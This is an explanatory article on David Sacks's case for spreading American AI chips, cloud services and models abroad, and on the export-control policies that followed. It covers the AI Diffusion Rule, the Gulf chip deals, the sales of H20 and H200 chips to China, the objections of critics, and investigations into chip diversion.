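# David Sacks's argument for maximizing the global market share of American AI

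## What does David Sacks argue about American AI exports?

David Sacks is an American technology investor who advised President Donald Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from the start of 2025 until March 2026. In that role he argued that the United States wins its AI race with China if most of the world runs on American chips, cloud services and models, and that Washington should therefore help American companies sell them abroad. He warned against a world that runs on Chinese models and on chips from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips.

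Fortune (2024) reported that Trump picked Sacks in December 2024, after Sacks had helped him raise money from technology donors. On March 26, 2026, Sacks said he was leaving the post because his time as a special government employee, a kind of temporary official, had ended. According to Reuters, he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He had already led that committee of outside experts in 2025.

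### The AI stack and the Diffusion Rule

The AI "stack" is the industry's term for the layers that deliver AI: chips, then data centers and the cloud services that rent out their computing power, then models, then applications. A buyer can use different suppliers for different layers. A bank in Kenya might run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in a Microsoft-owned data center, and whether it counts as an American customer depends on which layer is being counted.

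An export control requires a government license to send a product abroad or to certain buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licenses for AI chips. From 2022, BIS required licenses for advanced AI chips bound for China and some other countries. In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, it extended the requirement to the whole world through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required companies to comply from May 15.

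The rule sorted countries into three groups, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Eighteen partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could keep buying almost freely. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained shut out. All other countries, including Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states, fell in between. Gregory Allen, who directs the AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained in CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) that when sorting countries, officials had looked for a record of stopping smugglers as well as an alliance with the US.

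Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, over 2025 to 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Allen calculated that this equaled about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, half of what Elon Musk's xAI then had in its Tennessee data center. A government that gave Washington security assurances could double its cap, and orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips a year per buyer did not need a license.

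Companies could avoid the country caps by getting approval. A cloud company from a partner country could apply for a general approval and then build data centers almost anywhere, if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in partner countries and less than 7% in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. A company from the middle group could seek approval for one country at a time, with a limit equivalent to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027.

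The rule also covered model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, which BIS had never controlled before. Exporters would have needed a license to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and BIS would normally have refused one for a recipient outside the partner countries. The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models weaker than the best open one.

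Sacks later attacked the rule, but in Allen's view it aimed to shift Nvidia's sales toward trusted places without reducing them. Allen also saw a strong reason for countries that wanted very large data centers to invite in approved American cloud companies, which could build beyond the caps. The rule's designers and Sacks both wanted American technology abroad but disagreed about whether Washington should ration it.

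Sacks made his case on May 13, 2025, two days before the diffusion rule's compliance date, at an investment forum in Riyadh during Trump's tour of the Gulf. He said the policy began as a way to keep advanced chips from "countries of concern" and was never meant to cover friends and allies. Maccioni, Saba and colleagues, reporting for Reuters, also quote him as saying that there was "a great deal of misunderstanding" about diversion, the movement of chips from an approved buyer to a barred one. He saw no such risk with a friend like Saudi Arabia. His larger complaint was commercial. In Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, US explore ways to build next generation of AI* (2025), he compares chips to iPhones, whose worldwide spread he says was good for the United States and would not have happened under a diffusion rule.

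The same day, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a formal repeal. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule burdened companies and insulted dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. Older rules still controlled chip exports to more than 40 countries, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, so the change freed less trade than the announcement might suggest. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the order not to enforce was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told exporters that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. An investors' newsletter, Gayed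 (2026), has since reported the formal repeal in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. Restored versions of the earlier license requirements took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The argument in five steps

Sacks made the argument in pieces, in speeches and interviews between May and December 2025. Put in order, it goes like this.

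1. Countries will buy AI from someone. A government that cannot have the American stack will turn to China and adopt the Chinese one, Sacks said in a television interview whose transcript is on Dailymotion and which Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025) dates to October 6. He had said the same of the Gulf states in June: to refuse them was to push them "into the arms of China", in the words that GovCIO's *White House AI Czar Outlines Industry’s Role in Global AI Race* records.

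2. The supplier that arrives early attracts developers and partners. In Riyadh Sacks described how Silicon Valley companies do it. They publish an API, an interface through which other people's programs can use a product, and outsiders start building on it without so much as a contract.

3. What the outsiders build, and what they get used to, makes leaving expensive. Sacks called this "powerful lock in" when he spoke to the radio host Hugh Hewitt, who published the interview as *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025).

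4. Sales pay for the seller's next generation of products. A chipmaker with a large market can expand production and bring its costs down.

5. A refused sale therefore helps Huawei grow. The customer, the developers and the money all go to Huawei, which can then, Sacks told Hewitt, export cheap chips all over the world.

Sacks cites as a precedent 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States has already lost a similar race to China.

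Sacks's argument assumes that a country refused American chips can turn to Huawei, which is possible only if Huawei has chips to spare. In Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025), Sacks put Huawei a year and a half or two years behind Nvidia. In the same interview, on June 20, he urged American companies to saturate world demand "while we have this market to ourselves". If they did have it to themselves, a country that Washington refused in 2025 would mostly have waited or made do with less. The damage would come later, when Huawei caught up and found customers who had not yet committed to a supplier. The argument therefore depends largely on how fast Huawei can expand.

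The fourth step is also weaker on Nvidia's revenue than on Huawei's. Allen noted that in January 2025 Nvidia had more than one willing customer for every chip its Taiwanese manufacturer could make, so a chip that Washington keeps from one country goes to another, and Nvidia has just as much to spend on its next design. The step then rests on the money that Huawei gains, which is the half Sacks usually stresses.

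### How CUDA makes switching costly

Sacks's example of the third step is CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. An AI chip performs huge numbers of small calculations at once, and programmers use CUDA to tell Nvidia's chips which ones to do. Engineers have spent years speeding up libraries of ready-made routines built on CUDA, such as routines for multiplying large tables of numbers. A team that trains a model on Nvidia chips uses these routines, often through a more general toolkit, and writes its own where none fits. Over time its engineers learn which arrangements run fast and which crash.

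Code written for CUDA needs changes to run on a Huawei chip. A team that switches has to find Huawei's equivalent of each CUDA routine it uses, rewrite its custom routines, fix new bugs and check that the model still gives the same results. That can take months, while a competitor that stayed with CUDA improves its product. CUDA also becomes more attractive as more people use it, which economists call a network effect. Each team that stays adds code and experienced engineers that the next team can draw on.

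Sacks told Hewitt that China has several hundred thousand AI developers who would rather stay with Nvidia. If they lose access to it, he argued, they will start writing for Huawei, and their work will improve its software, which is its weakest point. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, takes much the same view in The Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang*, a published conversation in which he says the depth of the ecosystem is what really protects CUDA. Huang has a financial interest in this argument because Nvidia sells the chips. The example also comes from the layer of AI where the argument is strongest, since switching takes work for people who program chips but may take hardly any for someone who only uses a chatbot.

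### Three conditions and a test

On June 10, 2025, at a Washington conference that Amazon's cloud business held for government customers, Sacks named three conditions for winning the AI race, MeriTalk reported. The first is innovation, which he wanted to leave to private companies. The second is infrastructure, where he wanted the United States to have the most computing power, ideally far more than China. He thought China had one advantage here, since it had doubled its electricity grid in a decade while the American grid had hardly grown. The third is having the biggest ecosystem, and his argument about exports concerns this condition.

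Sacks also told the audience that China was perhaps three to six months behind in AI, according to CIO Dive. He thought Huawei was at least a year and a half behind Nvidia. That difference helps explain why his case for exports relies so heavily on chips, where he thought the American lead was long enough to use.

By Sacks's test, the United States will have won if American technology makes up, say, "80 percent of global compute" in five years, and lost if Huawei has that share instead.

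Sacks kept using the 80% figure in the following months, but he changed what it measured. In Pittsburgh on July 15, he spoke of American companies having an 80% market share, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025). By October, he was applying the figure to the American stack as a whole, against a Chinese stack of Huawei chips and models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had startled the industry that January.

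These are different quantities. A data center in Virginia full of Nvidia chips raises the American share of global compute even if nobody abroad buys anything. The market share of companies could mean revenue, chips shipped or people served, and Sacks did not specify which. The Kenyan bank that runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips is an American success by the June measure and a mixed result by the October one. Sacks also put "say" before the number, using it to illustrate what victory would look like in 2030. He gave no starting figure and did not say how he would judge an American share of, for instance, 55%.

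### Selling to the world and selling to China

Sacks defended two policies that are easily confused. One is to sell freely to countries other than China, subject to security requirements. The other is to sell chips that are no longer Nvidia's best to China.

In June 2025, Sacks supported keeping advanced chips from China while selling them to other countries. Nextgov's *Trump’s AI and Crypto Czar touts AI policy that prioritizes U.S. proliferation* (2025) reported that he told the Amazon conference he did not want advanced semiconductors going to America's adversaries. Ten days later, on Fox Business, he said there were "good arguments" for keeping leading-edge chips from China and that his worry was about sales elsewhere. "I think restricting China makes sense," he said, and the aim was to "win the rest of the world".

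The second policy appears in his statements by mid-July, when Nvidia was about to resume selling China the H20, a chip it had weakened to meet export rules. In *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, Lowe (2025) reports that Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and stressed the need to take market share from Huawei. At a Salesforce conference that autumn, he added a reason unrelated to ecosystems. China had recently restricted its rare earth exports, and Sacks said that as long as the United States needs things from China, it will have to give something back, in remarks quoted in The Daily Wire's *Trump Admin Faces Critical AI Decision*.

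Throughout 2025 Sacks opposed selling China the newest chips, but he came to consider more chips old enough to sell. In July he put the H20 in that group. By December 16, when he spoke to Hewitt, he had added the H200, a much stronger chip, which he described as "lagging". The description compares the H200 with Nvidia's latest product, not with the best chip Huawei can make. Sacks granted that people would always argue about where to draw the line.

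The two policies also need different defenses. If Nvidia sells chips to Saudi Arabia, they could be diverted to China, or China could rent their computing power remotely. Selling to China directly adds to Chinese computing power, which narrows the gap that Sacks named as his second condition for winning. He accepted this for older chips because he expected Huawei to lose revenue and Chinese developers to stay with CUDA.

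That bargain requires China to buy the chips. Relying on a *Financial Times* article, Sacks told Hewitt that Beijing was not going to let them in because it wanted to reserve the world's second-largest chip market for Huawei. If so, Huawei would keep its Chinese customers whatever exports Washington permits.

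## How did the argument become export policy?

While Sacks made his case in Riyadh, Trump announced the first deals that put it into practice. Sacks had helped negotiate the largest deal, with the United Arab Emirates. Two months later he co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan, and Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an export program.

### Chips for the Gulf

The Emirati deal centers on a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would use five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Hancock (2026) writes in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that it would be the largest such site outside the United States. The first large part is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati firm G42 is developing with American companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother,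 controls G42.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with data centers in the country would get the rest. In return, the UAE promised to guard against diversion of the chips and to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as its own.

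G42's share of the deal departed less from the AI Diffusion Rule than the headline figure suggests. Its share was 300,000 chips over 2025 to 2027, and the rule would have allowed an approved Emirati company the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027. Nvidia's newer chips would have used up that allowance faster, because the limit measured computing power. The deal departed more from the rule for American cloud companies, which the rule would have limited to putting less than 7% of their AI computing power in the UAE.

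The Saudi buyer was Humain, an AI company that the kingdom launched the same week. Nvidia agreed to sell it 18,000 chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years.

The licenses took until November 2025, when Commerce allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which are Nvidia chips of the Blackwell generation, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. G42's limit was about a third of what the preliminary agreement would have given it in one year. On the day of the approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, 17 times as many as it was allowed.

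Microsoft was further along. That month, it said it already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the UAE under Biden-era licenses. The Trump administration had since licensed the equivalent of another 60,400.

G42's managers said in January 2026 that they expected their first advanced chips within months, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian trade report. Those chips were to run the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, 4% of the planned campus. In late October that part was still due to open before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. That month, Humain and Nvidia announced a plan to deploy about 27,000 chips in Saudi Arabia, starting in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments to begin in mid-2027, two years after the original deal.

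By then Washington had made it much easier for the UAE to buy AI chips. On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the country into a more trusted export category. G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies including Amazon, Apple and xAI no longer need licenses for AI chips there, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the exemption covers only the UAE government and approved companies.

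G42's exemption is also time-limited, allowing it to buy freely for at least nine months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American investors. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, describes this as a requirement for G42 to meet within the nine months. The UAE has also committed to matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

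On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department (2026) also agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. A third are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the rest are for data centers that American companies operate there. The conditions cover physical security, remote access (renting a chip's computing power from another country) and checks on who the customers are. Commerce described them as similar to those in its earlier Gulf deals.

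Here too, American companies get most of the chips. That partly answers the objection that Washington is giving up control of the hardware, but the data centers are still in the Gulf.

### Would Huawei have supplied the region?

Critics say the deals move strategically important computing power to places the United States cannot fully protect. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, granted that the UAE had been a good partner against Iran but doubted that it had "demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure". ServerNews reported during the 2026 war with Iran that Iranian drones had damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and that Iran had threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. Other critics fear that Gulf companies will rent their computing power to Beijing, a practice that BIS restricted in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced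 Semiconductors* (2026).

Sacks replied that Huawei would supply the region if America did not. In 2025, Huawei could not have supplied nearly as many chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to Chinese companies. The Emirati agreement alone provided for up to 500,000 a year. Sacks was right that Huawei wanted the market and was looking for customers in the Gulf, but Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that it was offering older chips in the low thousands.

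G42's history doesn't fully support either side. Before its 2024 partnership with Microsoft, G42 reportedly agreed to give up its dealings with China in exchange for American technology. It preferred the American stack, as Sacks would expect. But it made that choice while Washington was limiting chip exports, and the threat of being refused chips seems to have led it to drop Chinese suppliers.

By July 2026 the administration was giving a different reason for favoring the UAE. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS cited the country's status as a major defense partner and its support for American interests, including in the strikes on Iran. Emirati officials had approached the White House directly after the war began. Some members of Congress suspected another motive. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said that because of Tahnoon's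 financial ties to Trump, the decision might be an illegal exchange of favors. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

Nvidia's side of the Gulf business has also become less certain. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive in November 2026. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Hancock that Nvidia would probably honor its contracts but announce fewer new deals and focus more on compliance.

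### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Sacks signed its introduction with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The AI Action Plan proposed exporting the full American stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Its warning that failing to meet foreign demand would be "an unforced error", because allies would turn to America's rivals, repeats the first step of Sacks's argument almost word for word.

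The plan also keeps export controls and proposes to tighten some of them. It treats "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced computing power as a matter of national security. It recommends that the government explore ways to verify where chips are, to detect diversion, and that it monitor countries where the risk is high. It would extend controls on chipmaking machines to more of their components. It also urges the government to press allies to adopt matching controls, possibly with tariffs if they refuse.

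This is consistent with what Sacks was saying in June 2025. The plan left open how old a chip had to be before Nvidia could sell it to China, and he and the supporters of export controls soon began to disagree about that.

### The American AI Exports Program

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to create a program to help groups of companies sell abroad. The department launched the American AI Exports Program on October 21, 2025. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* describes plans for a dedicated export team, a website to connect American companies with "trusted foreign buyers", and help from US embassies.

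The program's main product is the full-stack export package. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists five parts:

1. hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. systems that prepare and label data
3. AI models
4. security for those models and systems
5. applications for a particular use, such as health care, farming or government administration

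A foreign health ministry might, for example, get Nvidia servers, software to organize its patient records, an OpenAI model, protection against hackers and a tool that drafts referral letters. It would not have to find five suppliers and make their products work together.

Companies can apply in two ways. A "pre-set" group of companies offers all five parts as a standing package and does not need a buyer. An "on-demand" group forms around a particular foreign opportunity and supplies only the parts the deal requires, according to the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026).

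An American company must lead each pre-set group. Foreign companies may join, but companies from a "country of concern", such as China, may not, even as subcontractors. The Commerce Department presumes the hardware is American enough if at least 51% of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. That threshold could be hard to meet for a package built on Nvidia chips, most of which a Taiwanese company makes, but officials may approve a package that falls short.

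The rules for models are similar. Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company behind the model. A package can instead use an open-weight model from a friendly country if a qualifying American company deploys and supports it. Chinese open-weight models are excluded. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the model, or most of the hardware, for a package sold in its own country. Commerce accepts that some governments will want a national model, and it will back a mostly American package around one. It would be difficult to count such a sale toward an American share of the world market.

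The commerce secretary decides which packages to designate, after consulting the secretaries of state, war and energy and the White House science office. They consider whether each package would serve the national interest, taking into account security and the order's aim to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". They do not rank the applications or score them by a formula.

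A designated package goes on a menu that American officials present to foreign buyers. It may receive:

- introductions to foreign governments and advocacy on its behalf
- priority review of export licenses
- referrals to federal agencies that offer loans, guarantees or insurance

Commerce guarantees none of these. BIS can still refuse a license, a lending agency can still turn down a loan, and officials can support a competing bid.

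A designation also does not determine what the buyer ends up using. The program makes it easier to adopt the whole American stack, but an individual sale may include only some of the five parts, and the buyer can get the rest from China.

### From 78 applications to 33 packages

The Commerce Department took applications for pre-set packages from April 1 to June 30, 2026. In *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), which opened the call, Under Secretary William Kimmitt said he wanted the next generation of the world's AI infrastructure to use American technology, standards and values. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) announced on July 6 that the department had received 78 applications.

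The department had intended to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so decisions on the last applications were due by about September 19. But it did not announce its first selections until mid-November. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) that the department had chosen 33 packages. From November 30, companies could submit proposals for specific export opportunities where officials had already identified demand.

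After 13 months, the program had made 33 designations and was only starting to take applications tied to particular deals. A pre-set group could receive a designation without having a customer, so the 33 designations do not represent 33 sales. The Gulf chip deals came from separate negotiations between governments.

Just before the selections, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration would name more than two dozen American companies as AI "national champions" to help them win business abroad. They included Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026). The April call for proposals uses nearly the same term, "National Champion Enterprises", but for the foreign companies that may supply a model or hardware for their home market.

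### When Washington restricts the models it wants to export

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, and the government asked OpenAI to limit a release.

Restrictions like these weaken the sales pitch, though a government may have good security reasons to hold back a powerful model. Customers usually use a closed American model over the internet, on computers run by the developer or a cloud company. If Washington tells the developer to limit access, customers can lose a model they have built their own products on. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model keeps a working copy whatever the two governments decide later.

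Sacks's warning about refused chip sales also applies to models, perhaps more strongly, because a customer can often replace a model faster than it can a data center. A foreign ministry choosing a supplier for ten years has to consider whether it will still have access in the third. China is also deciding which of its companies may sell abroad. According to Stan, Chinese state media said in October 2026 that Beijing had cleared the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas.

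### Sacks's investments

The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks, a venture capitalist who had kept his role at his firm, Craft Ventures, could profit from the policies he was shaping. His financial disclosures listed 708 technology investments by the newspaper's count, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The newspaper also reported that his work on chip exports had helped Nvidia. Sacks responded that the article strung together anecdotes that did not support its headline. His spokeswoman called the conflict-of-interest claim false and said that government service had cost him money. The White House had given him two ethics waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency in March and one for AI in June, which let him work on policy in both fields while he still held investments in them. According to the waivers, he had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI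 assets, but the *Times* noted that they did not give the value of his remaining holdings.

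## Why do supporters of export controls object?

Most objections to Sacks's policy do not depend on whether he has owned technology shares. They come from members of Congress in both parties, former security officials and some people in the AI industry, a group the press often calls China hawks. These critics oppose selling advanced chips to China and doubt that chips sold to other countries stay out of Chinese hands.

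Some supporters of export controls also object to Sacks's use of market share to measure success in AI. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said the AI race was "not simply about market share" when Jensen Huang testified on December 3, 2026, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

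### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the Biden administration barred it from selling better chips there. The H20 is slow at calculation compared with an H100, but it moves data in and out of memory fast, which makes it useful for running a trained model. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a license to send the H20 to China, and sales stopped. Nvidia warned investors that the restriction could cost it up to $5.5 billion.

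The administration reversed itself in July and promised licenses. In August, Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Export licenses exist to protect national security, and a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military.

On December 8, 2025, Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government this time. The H200 does more than six times as many calculations per second as the H20. The newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

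BIS wrote the decision into its rules on January 15, 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse a license for such a chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it judges each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 units of total processing performance, the measure that the AI Diffusion Rule used for its country caps. The H200 scores about 15,800. There is also a limit on memory speed, which the H200 and AMD's MI325X both meet. The exporter has to certify several things:

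- The sale will not delay any American customer's order or use up factory capacity needed for American customers' chips.
- Total shipments of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm what the chips can do.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and keep barred ones from using the chips remotely.

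The applicant must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries. BIS expected the change to add about 100 license applications a year.

The testing condition also lets the government collect revenue. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, and the new policy does not cover chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that the chips must pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them. The government may take its share as an import tariff because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

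Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed some of its staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

### Are older chips safe to sell?

Sacks expected that selling China older chips would take revenue from Huawei and keep Chinese developers writing for CUDA. He also presented the policy as a continuation of an old one, telling Hugh Hewitt that Republicans and Democrats had long agreed to keep leading-edge chips from China and to let it buy lagging ones.

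That is a fair description of the H20, which Nvidia sold in China under Biden, but not of the H200. The Biden administration based its export limits on performance, and the H200 has exceeded them since Nvidia announced it. Nvidia can make any chip "lagging" by releasing a better one, but the older chip remains just as useful to a Chinese laboratory.

Supporters of export controls think computing power is what China lacks most. It has plenty of engineers and electricity, and its models are close behind America's. *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025) reports that Sacks put China only months behind in AI, and that the White House later clarified that he meant models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. If chips are the wider gap, as Sacks's own estimates suggest, selling them helps China where it most needs help. John Moolenaar, the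 Republican chairman of the House committee on China, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged the Commerce Department in July 2025 to keep the H20 chip from China.

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest here, as Huang does on the other side. Sacks had already told Hewitt that the nuclear analogy was "highly overstretched". He said that any consumer can use the best AI models, but accepted that the technology also has military uses.

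Much of the dispute is about that analogy. Counting customers makes sense if AI is mainly a consumer technology, since a Chinese customer for an American company is one that Huawei did not get. But if AI is closer to a weapon, the measure should be how much of it the adversary has. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Scott's committee, takes the second view. She told the December hearing that she had not met a single American who would let the Chinese military use American AI against the United States. She accused Huang and his friends in the administration of selling out for money.

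The critics also doubt that the sales would hurt Huawei, because Beijing will support the company whatever Washington does. Sacks largely agreed about Beijing's support. He told Hewitt that Beijing was giving Huawei a "huge market subsidy" by keeping Nvidia out.

China's control over imports weakens Sacks's case. Its government can let in only as many Nvidia chips as it needs to cover what Huawei cannot make. Huawei then still sells everything it produces, and China has more computing power than it would have had without the imports. Sacks's point about CUDA holds up better, because an engineer who trains models on an H200 keeps writing for Nvidia's software even if Huawei has not lost a sale. Supporters of selling chips to China would have to show that this reliance on Nvidia's software is worth more to the United States than the extra computing power is to China.

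Another objection is that advanced chips are scarce. The January rule protects only US customers' orders, not those of buyers in countries such as India or Kenya. TSMC could use the capacity that goes into an H200 for China to make a chip for one of the countries Sacks wanted to win over, so his two policies compete when supply is short.

The sales are also hard to reconcile with Sacks's wish for a large American lead in computing power. Huang endorsed much the same goal in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate. He wrote that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country.

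The 50% cap is somewhat reassuring, because at least two H200s must go to American customers for every one that goes to China. American customers can also buy Blackwell chips, which China cannot. But the cap does not count the chips that Huawei makes or those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and any H200 that reaches China makes the American lead smaller than it would otherwise be.

### China turns most of the chips away

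Beijing was never eager for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H20 chip. In the summer of 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to license its sale again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over supposed security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

Early H200 exports followed much the same pattern. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In July 2026, six months after the rule change, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

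China began to let in some H200 chips that August, case by case, starting with ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, a tenth of that allowance.

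About 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is twice as many chips as Washington agreed to authorize for Qatar through 2028, and no developer in China or anywhere else was using them while they were in storage.

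Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips from the H200's generation to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told investors on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on October 25. She said it had no plans to sell more but did not say why.

Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, which supports Sacks's belief that their developers prefer Nvidia, but their government overruled them. As a result, China gained far less computing power from legal sales than the critics had feared, but Huawei kept nearly all of the market that Sacks had hoped to take from it.

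### Two-ton racks

Sacks was confident that chips sold elsewhere would stay there. Alper reported that at Amazon's Washington conference in June 2025, Sacks complained that people talk about chips as if a smuggler could hide them in a briefcase. He said they actually come in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, and that it is "very easy" to verify that they are in the right place.

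An inspector can count the racks in a data center, but someone has to make the visit and then go back, because the owner can move the servers later. A rack's two-ton weight is not much of an obstacle to moving it, since a large car weighs about as much and shipping companies carry cars across oceans every day.

That same month, agents from the Commerce Department and Singaporean investigators were carrying out this kind of check on Megaspeed. The Singapore-based cloud company serves Chinese customers with Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and US officials suspect it of sending some chips on to China. Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, according to a government statement cited by Tang (2026) in *Trump administration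 moves to block China from indirect access*. But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had since imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

The central allegation, that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, is still unproven. The Justice and Commerce departments have promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Singapore says it has looked into possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia is also investigating whether chips left the country.

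Huang has changed his position on chip diversion, but it is unclear whether he has done so on Megaspeed. He resigned on November 12 amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. On December 1 he spent 11 hours answering questions from two House committees. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of them, said afterward that Huang had admitted under oath, after earlier denials, that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. In the account quoted by Gioino (2026) in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, Meeks did not say whose chips they were.

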